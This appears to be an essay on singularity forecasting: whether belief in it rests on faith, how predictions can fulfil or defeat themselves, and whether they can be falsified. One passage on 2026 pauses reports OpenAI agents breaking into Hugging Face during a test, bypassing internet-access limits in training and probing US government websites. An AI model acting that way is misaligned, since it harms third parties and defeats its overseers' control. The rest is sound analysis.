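In 2012, the evidence for human-level AI was mostly indirect. Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed a milestone: a machine would be given a simple function in standard mathematical notation and write a program to compute it. Vinge suspected that software at the time could already compete with people at this. AI systems now write much longer programs from descriptions in plain English.

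In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The leading systems of 2026 are more capable than these.

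These results would be much more surprising if human thought depended on a power that computers lack than if it didn't. They don't prove that machines will match people at everything, since short chats and competition problems are a small part of what people do. But someone who expects human-level AI within a few decades can now support that view with observations, so it is much harder to say she relies on faith than it was in 2012.

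The results of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about whether AI will reach superintelligence. They would probably have looked much the same whether AI was going to stall a little above human level or an intelligence explosion was on its way. AI systems already help engineers build the next generation of systems, as Good's loop requires, but nobody has been able to observe whether the gains grow or shrink over many rounds without people in charge.

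Believers in superintelligence still have no agreed account of what they are predicting, so another part of the 2012 charge holds. Bringsjord and his colleagues complained that they had searched believers' writings for an account of how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence and found none. Vinge offered them a machine that passes a demanding Turing test and then runs much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". This is specific enough to test, but Chalmers explicitly says that speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, and his own comparison with a mouse provides no scale for measuring it.

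Some forecasters revise their dates in response to evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, writes that he and his colleagues monitor new evidence, adjust their expectations and plan to publish revisions every quarter. Fideists do not behave this way, although groups whose prophecies have failed also revise their dates.

### Commitment without certainty

Vinge accepted that some of the people who build new technology may be "somewhat fideistic", or reliant on faith. He said that without such entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures, but society would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. On this view, a founder's overconfidence can benefit society even when it harms her.

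But people who act before there is proof need not be overconfident. An investor who sees a 5% chance of getting back a hundred times her money can expect five times her stake on average, so she can invest while believing she will probably lose the money. Chalmers reasons similarly about research on the singularity. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he says, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now. They could do so without believing that it will happen.

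This argument differs from Pascal's wager in two ways. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, whereas Chalmers gives people a reason to act. An infinite reward also makes any probability above zero enough, however weak the evidence. The investor's reward is finite, so if her 5% turns out to be 0.5%, she would lose half her money on average and should keep it in the bank.

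The objection therefore does not show that accepting something before it is proven requires faith, because an investor like this one does not have to believe anything the evidence does not support.

### A story like a religious one

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the singularity of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "Apocalyptic AI". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes its main beliefs. Believers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They think people feel alienated because their brains learn slowly and their bodies die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this alienation, and they expect people to enter it by uploading their minds into machines. In the ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, God likewise defeats evil,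 founds a new kingdom and gives the faithful glorified bodies to live in for ever.

The comparison fits Moravec's version of the singularity, since he wanted to move minds out of the body altogether, but it hardly fits Good's, because Good's ultraintelligent machine offers nobody eternal life. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, notes that Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies, which is closer to Kurzweil's merger. Geraci mainly argues that these promises, plausible or not, shape public discussion of robots and the reasons people give for funding them.

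*The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical writer whose books sold in the millions. In 1970, Lindsey suggested that the end times could come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. Like Kurzweil, he expected a transformation of the cosmos in distinct stages, beginning within a generation. But Lindsey got his forty years from a verse in Matthew's Gospel, while Kurzweil got his dates from measurements of computing power. Kurzweil's method may be unreliable, but other people can repeat his measurements and check whether the trend has continued.

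The likeness to religion is awkward for some believers in the singularity. The anthropologist Beth Singler describes communities that are openly atheist and deride religion, yet return to religious stories when they talk about AI.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a similar comparison in 2012, in which uploading takes the place of resurrection. To explain its appeal, she drew on terror management theory, the idea that people defend themselves against the fear of death with beliefs that promise some kind of survival. She also objected to uploading itself. If a person is simply a pattern in a brain, a computer could run two copies of the pattern at once. The copies would be two distinct individuals, so they could not both be the original person, and neither would have a better claim to be. If this is right, uploading would not save anyone from death, even if the technology worked perfectly.

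Unlike the objection about copies, the resemblance to religion cannot show that a belief is false, and Proudfoot grants that explaining a belief in this way does not falsify it. In 1940, a forecast that a single bomb would soon burn a whole city would have sounded like the Book of Revelation, but it would have come true five years later because the physics was right. The resemblance still gives us a reason to look for a motive. If people expect a singularity because they are afraid of dying, they would expect it whether or not the technology was coming, and the number of believers would be very little evidence that it was.

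### Do forecasters date the event within their own lifetimes?

If fear of death drives the forecasts, forecasters should predict a singularity within their own lifetimes, because a later one would not comfort them. In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab collected public predictions that people would soon be able to upload their minds. She reported in a talk that each forecaster's date matched the year he would turn seventy. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

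Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, turned Maes's observation into a "law" named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau: most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Kelly gathered all the singularity predictions he could find and reported that in half of the cases the forecaster would live to see the event if he lived to 100, which is a very generous test. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045, so he fits Kelly's version but is 27 years too old for Maes's.

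Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the claim on a larger set of forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Twelve of the 55, or 22%, placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been scattered evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that window, so there is little sign of bunching.

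This result counts against the idea that people predict that AI will arrive at the very end of their lives, but wishful thinkers might be happy with any date before they die. If the hope of being saved by AI shaped forecasts, a sixty-year-old should predict it much sooner than a thirty-year-old. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that, in a revised version of the dataset, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI was -0.017, practically zero.

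Neither test fully addresses the motive that Proudfoot and Geraci describe. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, whereas uploading or a singularity might. The law could therefore hold for those predictions even though it fails for human-level AI. Maes's predictions were about uploading, so her data would have been the right data to check.

### Experts and everyone else

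Armstrong and Sotala examined a second suspicion, that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away. Such a date is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold him to it during his career. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two distributions looked almost identical, and 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. The experts also disagreed widely with one another, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved forecasts of when AI would arrive.

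They had reason to expect this. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI usually gets no feedback. Even so, the similar distributions of expert and non-expert predictions do not prove that experts know nothing, because the non-experts include journalists and writers, who may have repeated what experts told them.

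The data also had problems. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that researchers at AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by the same person and entries that were not about general AI. These removals, along with a few additions, reduced the number of predictions from 95 to 65. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of experts with non-experts, partly because it had depended on how similar the graphs looked.

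Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who think AGI is close are presumably more likely to work on it, so the earlier date may reflect who enters the field rather than what they learn there.

The evidence that forecasters always pick a date about twenty years ahead is also weak, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The paper adds, however, that if people keep making similar predictions as the decades pass, they are probably not basing them on what is happening in the world.

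Predictions that people volunteered in public also tended to be earlier than survey answers. AI Impacts compared the two across similar groups and found a gap of roughly a decade, though its size varied a good deal and the groups matched only loosely. People with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them, so the public debate can make AI seem closer than most researchers think it is, even if none of the forecasters is engaging in wishful thinking.

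## If believing a forecast helps it come true, does its success prove anything?

Public forecasts of advanced AI reach the investors who could pay for it, the engineers who could build it and the politicians who could stop it. If enough of these people believe a forecast, they may change what happens, which is the third premise of the objection. We could still check the forecast, as we could the council's forecast about electric cars, but we might learn much less from its success. If there is a singularity in 2045, Kurzweil's admirers will say that he understood how technology develops, while his critics may say that he persuaded enough rich people to pay for it.

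### Bank runs, bandwagons and wheat

In 1948, the American sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary, financially sound bank whose customers hear that it is about to fail. They all rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) gives his definition as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the belief come true. The philosopher Karl Popper later called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king in the Greek myth who fulfilled an oracle's prophecy by trying to escape it.

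In 1954, the American social scientist Herbert Simon applied the idea to elections. A published forecast may win votes for the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or for the predicted loser (the underdog effect). Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, repeats an example that the philosopher Roger Buck gave in 1963. An economist predicts a wheat glut and a fall in price. Farmers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so there is no glut, and the price may even rise a little.

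These are all reflexive predictions, which *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) defines broadly as predictions whose publication changes the probability of the predicted event. Earlier definitions were stricter. Buck required, among other things, that people believe the prediction and act on it, and that publishing it changes whether it comes true. In 1973, George Romanos dropped the belief requirement and asked only that the way someone words or spreads a prediction helps cause its success or failure. Kopec reads Romanos as meaning that publication must be sufficient to bring about the event. Hardly any prediction about society would then qualify, because chance nearly always plays some part in what happens.

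Kopec therefore calls a prediction strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to turn a false prediction true or a true one false, and weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event at all. He imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. Jones can win only if all ten vote for Jones, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Then a respected analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Now Smith can win only if all ten undecided voters choose Smith. The broadcast has reversed the odds, but the prediction is only weakly reflexive because Smith still has a tiny chance.

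Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, points out that a prediction can greatly change people's behaviour while hardly changing its own chance of success. A strict version of economic theory predicts that people will contribute nothing to a shared fund, because each of them benefits from what the others put in. In experiments that Marwell and Ames published in 1981, people usually contributed between 40% and 60% of their resources, but graduate students of economics contributed only about 20%. Selfish people may choose to study economics. But if studying it made the students more selfish, the theory brought their behaviour closer to its prediction without making the prediction true. Similarly, Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 might attract enough money to bring one about in 2070 instead of 2120, but the forecast would still be wrong.

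Harel makes the opposite objection, that Kopec's definition covers too much. A scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in certain journals may be right only because her own paper raised the total by one, even if nobody believed her prediction. Harel counts only cases in which people react to something they have come to believe, and those are the cases that matter for the objection to the singularity.

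### How much a success proves

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a forecast's success supports a theory. It is the probability of that success if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. The success supports the theory if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and does neither if the ratio is 1.

Kopec uses an election with three voters to show how publication can change this ratio. A, B and C each flip a fair coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If A votes for X, then X needs at least one of the other two votes and wins with probability 3/4. If A votes for Y, then X needs both of the other votes and wins with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so a win for X is fairly good evidence that A voted for him.

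Now the analyst announces his prediction over a loudspeaker. The effect on the ratio depends on who reacts, and how.

| Reaction to the announcement | Chance that X wins if A votes for X | Chance that X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X regardless | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B and C rally to X if A votes for Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| B and C rally to X if A votes for X | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

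Investors might react to a forecast about technology in any of these ways. If they pay for the work whether or not the forecaster's theory is sound, they act like B when B votes for X regardless, and success becomes weaker evidence for the theory. If they wait for signs that the theory is right before they pay, success becomes stronger evidence, because only sound theories get the money. In the voting example, when B and C rescue X after A has deserted him, X's win is evidence against the analyst's hypothesis, even though the analyst predicted it. A government could have a similar effect if it spent heavily on AI only when progress fell behind the forecast.

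A strongly self-fulfilling prediction cannot test a theory. Once published, it brings about the event whether the theory is right or wrong, so the event has probability 1 either way and the likelihood ratio is 1. If an economist predicts that a sound bank will fail, and its customers believe her and withdraw their money, the bank's failure is no evidence for or against her theory of banking.

Forecasts of technology are more likely to be weakly self-fulfilling. For example, a forecast that some machine will reach a milestone by 2035 could test the hypothesis that progress follows a law that does not depend on investment. With invented numbers, an unpublished forecast might have a 0.8 probability of coming true if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Success is then four times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so someone who began with 50% confidence in the law should raise it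 to 80%.

Suppose instead that publishing the forecast attracts money. If the law holds, the money raises the probability of success slightly, to 0.9, because somebody still has to pay for the machine that reaches the milestone. If the law does not hold, the money matters much more, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio is now 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so success should raise the undecided person's confidence in the law only to 60%.

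A failure is as strong evidence against the law with publication as without it. The ratio for a failure was 0.2 ÷ 0.8 without publication and is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 with it. Both equal 0.25, so her confidence should fall from 50% to 20% either way. The ratios match exactly only because of the numbers in this example. If the money had made no difference where the law holds, the probability of success there would have stayed at 0.8, and the ratio for a failure would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. A failure would then be weaker evidence than it was without publication, but it would still count more heavily against the law than a success would count for it.

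Kurzweil could reply that growing investment is part of his law, because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. A success that investment helped to produce would then count in his favour. This reply is fair if investors are responding to the falling price of computing, but less convincing if they are responding to his books.

Customers who believe their bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, but a machine's abilities don't depend on its builders' confidence in the same way. Belief can supply effort and money, and it can persuade a government to permit the work, but it can't make an infeasible thing feasible. European rulers paid alchemists for centuries to turn lead into gold, and none succeeded. So if machines do surpass people at every task, they will prove that such machines are feasible, no matter who paid for them or why. They would count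 against Roger Penrose's view that no computer could match the brain just as strongly as if nobody had predicted them. A self-fulfilling forecast raises doubts only about the theory behind it, such as Kurzweil's explanation of why the machines would arrive when they did.

### Moore's law as a target

The best-known forecast of this kind is Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling roughly every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975, he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The industry kept fairly close to that pace for decades.

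Moore himself did not think Moore's law was a law of nature. Sarma and colleagues quote him saying in 1996 that once people accept something like this, it "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He said everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to the predicted pace. A company that expects its rivals to double the number of components on a chip within two years has to plan to do the same, even if it would rather spend less.

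The industry also turned the forecast into a plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology road maps. To produce a denser chip, a chip maker needs purer materials, equipment that prints finer lines, and software that can lay out more components, and it buys these from different suppliers. If one supplier thinks the next generation of chips is ten years away, it has no reason to develop its product now, and everyone else has to wait. A road map gives them all the same date. Sarma and colleagues think a forecast can be useful in this way because it helps firms, investors and governments coordinate.

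It is hard to say how much of the trend the forecast caused. Moore had spent decades running a chip company, so his remark is good evidence of how managers thought. But the number of components had already been doubling before he published the forecast, so engineers could manage the early pace without a target. Customers would also have paid for better chips without the forecast.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took about eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite the same work for a broader estimate, that research productivity may be halving about every thirteen years. This is evidence against the hypothesis that progress follows a law that does not depend on investment. Chips improved at a steady rate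 while companies kept spending more, and some of them presumably spent more to stay on the predicted curve, so the smooth curve alone makes the law look better supported than it is.

Even so, the industry could not achieve everything it planned. Processor clock speeds had risen for decades, but they almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers had wanted faster chips and had the money to develop them, but they put several processor cores on each chip instead.

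### Do forecasts of AGI attract the money to build it?

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that expectations of AGI now steer investment and policy. He defines "deep hype" as a long-running habit of promising to transform civilisation at some undefined future time, which makes the promises hard to check now. Because these promises have no deadline, deep hype can keep attracting money for longer than ordinary hype, which often ends in disappointment within a few years. He thinks the vagueness of AGI also helps attract money, since investors can each hope for a different product.

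Belsunces Gonçalves's evidence consists of statements by AI leaders and the large sums their companies raised. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research. This shows that the promises and the investment came together, but not that the investment depended on the promises. By 2025 OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of users, which would have interested even an investor who did not believe in AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves describes his paper as theoretical and acknowledges that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of existing AI.

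He also cites reports that Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by a benchmark of at least $100 billion in profits. A forecast of AGI in this sense would be far more reflexive than a forecast about what a machine can do, because customers who believe in a product can make it profitable, but not intelligent, by buying it.

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, base their argument on rivalry. People who think AGI is inevitable want to reach it before anyone else, so they build it as fast as they can. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. This resembles Moore's explanation of why chip makers kept to the curve, and it is plausible for the same reason. A company can worry that a rival will reach AGI first without being sure that AGI is possible. But Fisher and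 Severini argue from incentives and do not test whether companies that believe in AGI behave differently from those that do not.

They do describe one case in which a prediction clearly affected politics. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement in which AI researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed measures towards the global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the warning, which makes the causal link fairly clear. However, the warning affected diplomats' plans, and there is no sign that it brought AGI any closer.

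Sarma and colleagues make the most general claim. They write that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators, which may speed up development, while pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. Apart from Moore's law, they offer no evidence of how large these effects are. An economist could look for some by comparing how much money AI companies raised shortly before and after an influential forecast, though she would have to account for other events in the same months.

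The link is sometimes easier to see in individual companies. DeepMind is now Google's main AI laboratory. Its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Kurzweil had helped to found. Shane Legg, one of the founders, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he has been trying to build it since.

Forecasters who can influence the outcome may also have a reason to exaggerate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a situation in which the probability of an event drifts towards the published forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a forecast moves this chance halfway towards itself. We score forecasters with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so a lower score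 is better. An honest forecaster who says 60% leaves the chance unchanged and can expect a score of 0.24. One who claims to be certain the event will happen raises the chance to 80% and can expect 0.20. Her score is better only because her forecast made the event easier to predict.

Shared beliefs also make agreement among forecasters less informative. Sarma and colleagues note that AI laboratories and forecasters belong to the same social networks and so can make the same mistakes. Fisher and Severini suspect that singularity writers influenced the experts whose survey answers others then quote as independent evidence. If a hundred researchers expect AGI soon because they all read the same book, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the book.

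### Warnings that could defeat themselves

Some forecasters hope to be wrong. Harel imagines a physicist who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days and knows that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer believes the prediction and invents a way to prevent the collision, so the prediction fails even though the physics was correct.

Forecasts of dangerous AI are often meant to work like this. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The leading companies carried on. Some of them did pause in 2026, but forecasts were not their only reason for concern. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite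 its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, an Axios report from August.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that had got round the limits on its internet access during training, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something its systems had already done. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

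Years of warnings about losing control of AI may have contributed to the pauses. Without those warnings, a company might have treated an escaped agent as an ordinary security fault. But the pauses came after the incidents, so they are weak evidence that forecasting dangerous AI can prevent it.

If warnings led to lasting restrictions, we would learn less from a failed forecast. In the invented example, the milestone had a probability of 0.8 if progress follows a law and 0.2 if it does not. Suppose governments respond to the forecast by limiting the work, and the probabilities drop to 0.3 and 0.1. A failure then gives a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that progress follows a law should lower it only to about 44%, instead of to 20% as before. A forecaster could then say that the milestone never came because people listened to her. We could check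 this by finding out what the governments restricted and whether it was enough to explain the delay.

### Can a forecast allow for its own effect?

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast could be right even though everyone reacts to it. They proved that under certain conditions at least one such forecast exists. *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out the idea with a function R, where R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows the forecast ŷ. A public forecast is correct when R(ŷ) = ŷ.

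For example, suppose AGI will take 20 years plus half the number of years forecasters announce, because investors lose interest when forecasts are long. If forecasters announce 20 years, investors put in more money and AGI takes 30, so the forecast speeds up the work but is still wrong. If they announce 60 years, investors put in less and it takes 50. If they announce 40 years, it takes 40, and the forecast is correct.

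Simon showed with a drawing why there must be such a number. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast and the outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve across the square shows the outcome for every forecast. It starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct.

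The proof requires the outcome to have a lowest and a highest possible value, and never to jump when the forecast changes slightly. Harel argues that the second condition often fails. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can be 20% or 30% but not 25%, so the outcome can move only in jumps. This seems a small problem in a large electorate, where a forecast can be wrong by one vote and still be good enough. Jumps in behaviour are more serious. Harel cites shoppers who will pay $39.99 for something but not $40.

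Governments could cause a much larger jump. Suppose they would ban work on AGI only if forecasters put it less than 30 years away, and that the ban would delay AGI until 50 years from now. Without a ban, AGI would arrive in 25 years. Then no public forecast of the date could be right, because any forecast under 30 years would lead to AGI in 50 years, and any forecast of 30 years or more would lead to AGI in 25.

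Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that for most self-defeating forecasts, at least one correct forecast is conceivable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) returns to the problem without assuming that outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts.

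A correct public forecast may also prove very little. If everyone trusts the economist who writes about the bank, customers will leave their savings there when she predicts that it will survive and withdraw them when she predicts that it will fail. Their response makes either forecast come true, so her success shows only that people listen to her.

Even where the conditions hold, a forecaster has to know how people will react to find the right number. A pollster may have some idea, because she has seen voters respond to polls in many elections. Forecasters of AGI have no such record. Harel adds that some reactions are creative, like the engineer's answer to the asteroid, and that nobody can foresee those from past behavior. Many readers of AGI forecasts are researchers trying to invent things, so the forecaster would have to predict their inventions as well.

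## Could a singularity prediction be shown to be false?

People can still check a forecast whose author misjudged how they would react to it, provided that it rules something out. In 1934, Karl Popper proposed this as the test of whether a claim is scientific. He called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would contradict it. Many falsifiable claims are true. The word only means that if the claim were false, we could find out.

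### What a forecast rules out

The prediction "There will be a singularity some day" is not falsifiable, because however long we wait, one could still happen later. A singularity would confirm the prediction and refute the opposite claim, that there will never be one, but no amount of waiting could prove that opposite claim.

A date removes this problem if everyone knows what to look for. Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 leaves unclear what would count as one. AI Impacts points out that if his singularity is a particular event, there is no obvious reason for it to happen when a year's new hardware is a billion times more powerful than all of today's human intelligence. It is also unclear why the changes he predicts for the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough to count. In 2046, two people could agree about everything that had happened and still disagree about whether he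 was right.

Some forecasters define their terms more precisely. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and another sceptic that economic growth would soon explode. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. In an ordinary year it grows by about 2%. Because the increase is measured from an earlier peak, a recovery from a recession doesn't count. The terms also name the official data series and say which estimate settles a close result. Only humans count as people, even if government statisticians later include AI systems in the population. MacAskill's side would also win if something other than AI caused the growth.

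MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which is a good bet for anyone who thinks the chance of such growth is above 20%. If the economy grows as usual, MacAskill will lose his $10,000 share, but that won't show that the chance was below 20%.

A single outcome cannot refute the prediction "There is a 70% chance of a singularity by 2045", because it allows a 30% chance that there is none by then. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Good's 1965 forecast as falsified even though it was also probabilistic. Good wrote only that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. If he meant a 60% chance, he allowed a 40% chance that no one would, which is what happened.

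The outcome is still evidence against his view. A sceptic who gave the machine a 10% chance would have given its absence 90%, which is 2.25 times the probability he gave it. We could learn more by scoring a forecaster on many such forecasts, but there can be only one first ultraintelligent machine.

### Timelines, scenarios, plans and metastatements

Much of what people write about the singularity doesn't predict an event with a date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorts these predictions into four types. The table applies the four types to claims about the singularity.

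| Type | Form | Example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | X will happen by a certain date | Kurzweil: a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | No computer has passed by the end of 2029 |
| Scenario | If X happens, Y will follow | Good: an ultraintelligent machine will lead to an intelligence explosion | The machine exists, but its successors are hardly any better |
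| Plan | If someone does X, they will achieve Y | Chalmers: simulating a brain closely enough will produce human-level AI | An accurate simulation does not behave intelligently |
| Issue or metastatement | A claim about an approach or the whole field | Penrose: no computer can match the brain | A computer matches it |

Scenarios and plans are conditional, so nobody can show them to be false until their conditions are met. Good's scenario is still untested after more than sixty years because nobody has built the machine it begins with. That isn't a fault in the scenario, but the lack of a refutation so far is no evidence for it.

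Some claims seem to rule out nothing, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for a falsifiable part of them. For example, in 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine could equal a human mind. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains a true sentence that it cannot prove, but Lucas thought people can see that the sentence is true. We can't derive from this argument any practical task at which a machine will fail. But the intuition behind it suggests a weaker prediction that engineers can test, which is that advanced AI will have trouble with sentences that refer to themselves.

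The same method works on Kurzweil's definition. If technology will transform human life irreversibly, one might expect output per person to rise by 15% in some year before 2045. Kurzweil may think this a poor translation of his definition, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that authors sometimes reject the predictions others extract from their work. Critics could then ask him for a better one.

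### Popper's case against predicting history

Popper had a more general objection to forecasts like Kurzweil's. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he argued against the idea that social scientists can discover where history is going. He had Marxists in mind, but two of his arguments also apply to the law of accelerating returns.

Trends differ from laws of nature. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, so physicists can use it to predict new cases, whereas a trend describes a particular stretch of history. Popper gave the example of population growth, which might continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. He accepted that people can explain a trend and predict that it will last as long as the conditions behind it do, but extending it without asking what those conditions are is a mistake.

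By this standard, the law of accelerating returns is a trend with an explanation, which is feedback. Kurzweil also points out that computing kept improving through the Great Depression and two world wars, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend on prosperity or peace. Armstrong and colleagues test trends by asking whether they would have survived if history had gone a little differently. They think Moore's law does well on this test, though it may need a free market, and they note that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. If it does need one, Kurzweil's forecast should say that computing will keep improving exponentially as long as competing firms have customers to pay them.

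Popper also argues that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. He reasons that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it.

This objection to Kurzweil is weaker than it seems, because forecasters can sometimes predict how fast knowledge will grow without predicting what it will contain. In 1975, Moore could not have described the chips of 1995, but he could estimate how many components they would have. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where enough work and money will reliably solve a problem, from "insight", where someone has to have a new idea. Moore's law is their best example of grind, since the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly regular curve. Their example of insight is the Riemann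 hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to prove since the nineteenth century, with no good way to predict when they will succeed.

Popper's argument is therefore serious only if human-level AI needs new ideas and not just more computing power and engineering. In that case it also counts against confident sceptics, because anyone who says that machines will not match people this century is predicting what researchers will fail to discover.

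Popper did not object to conditional predictions. He contrasted the forecast that a typhoon is coming with the claim that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand one. The second kind of claim tells people what they can achieve and how, much like what Armstrong and colleagues classify as a plan.

### Exponential curves and S-curves

The physicist Paul Davies reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Nature* and made a more practical objection to its curves. Exponential growth never lasts, he argued, because the conditions that allow it are temporary. Bacteria in a dish double in number until they run out of food. Their growth then slows, and the graph bends into an S.

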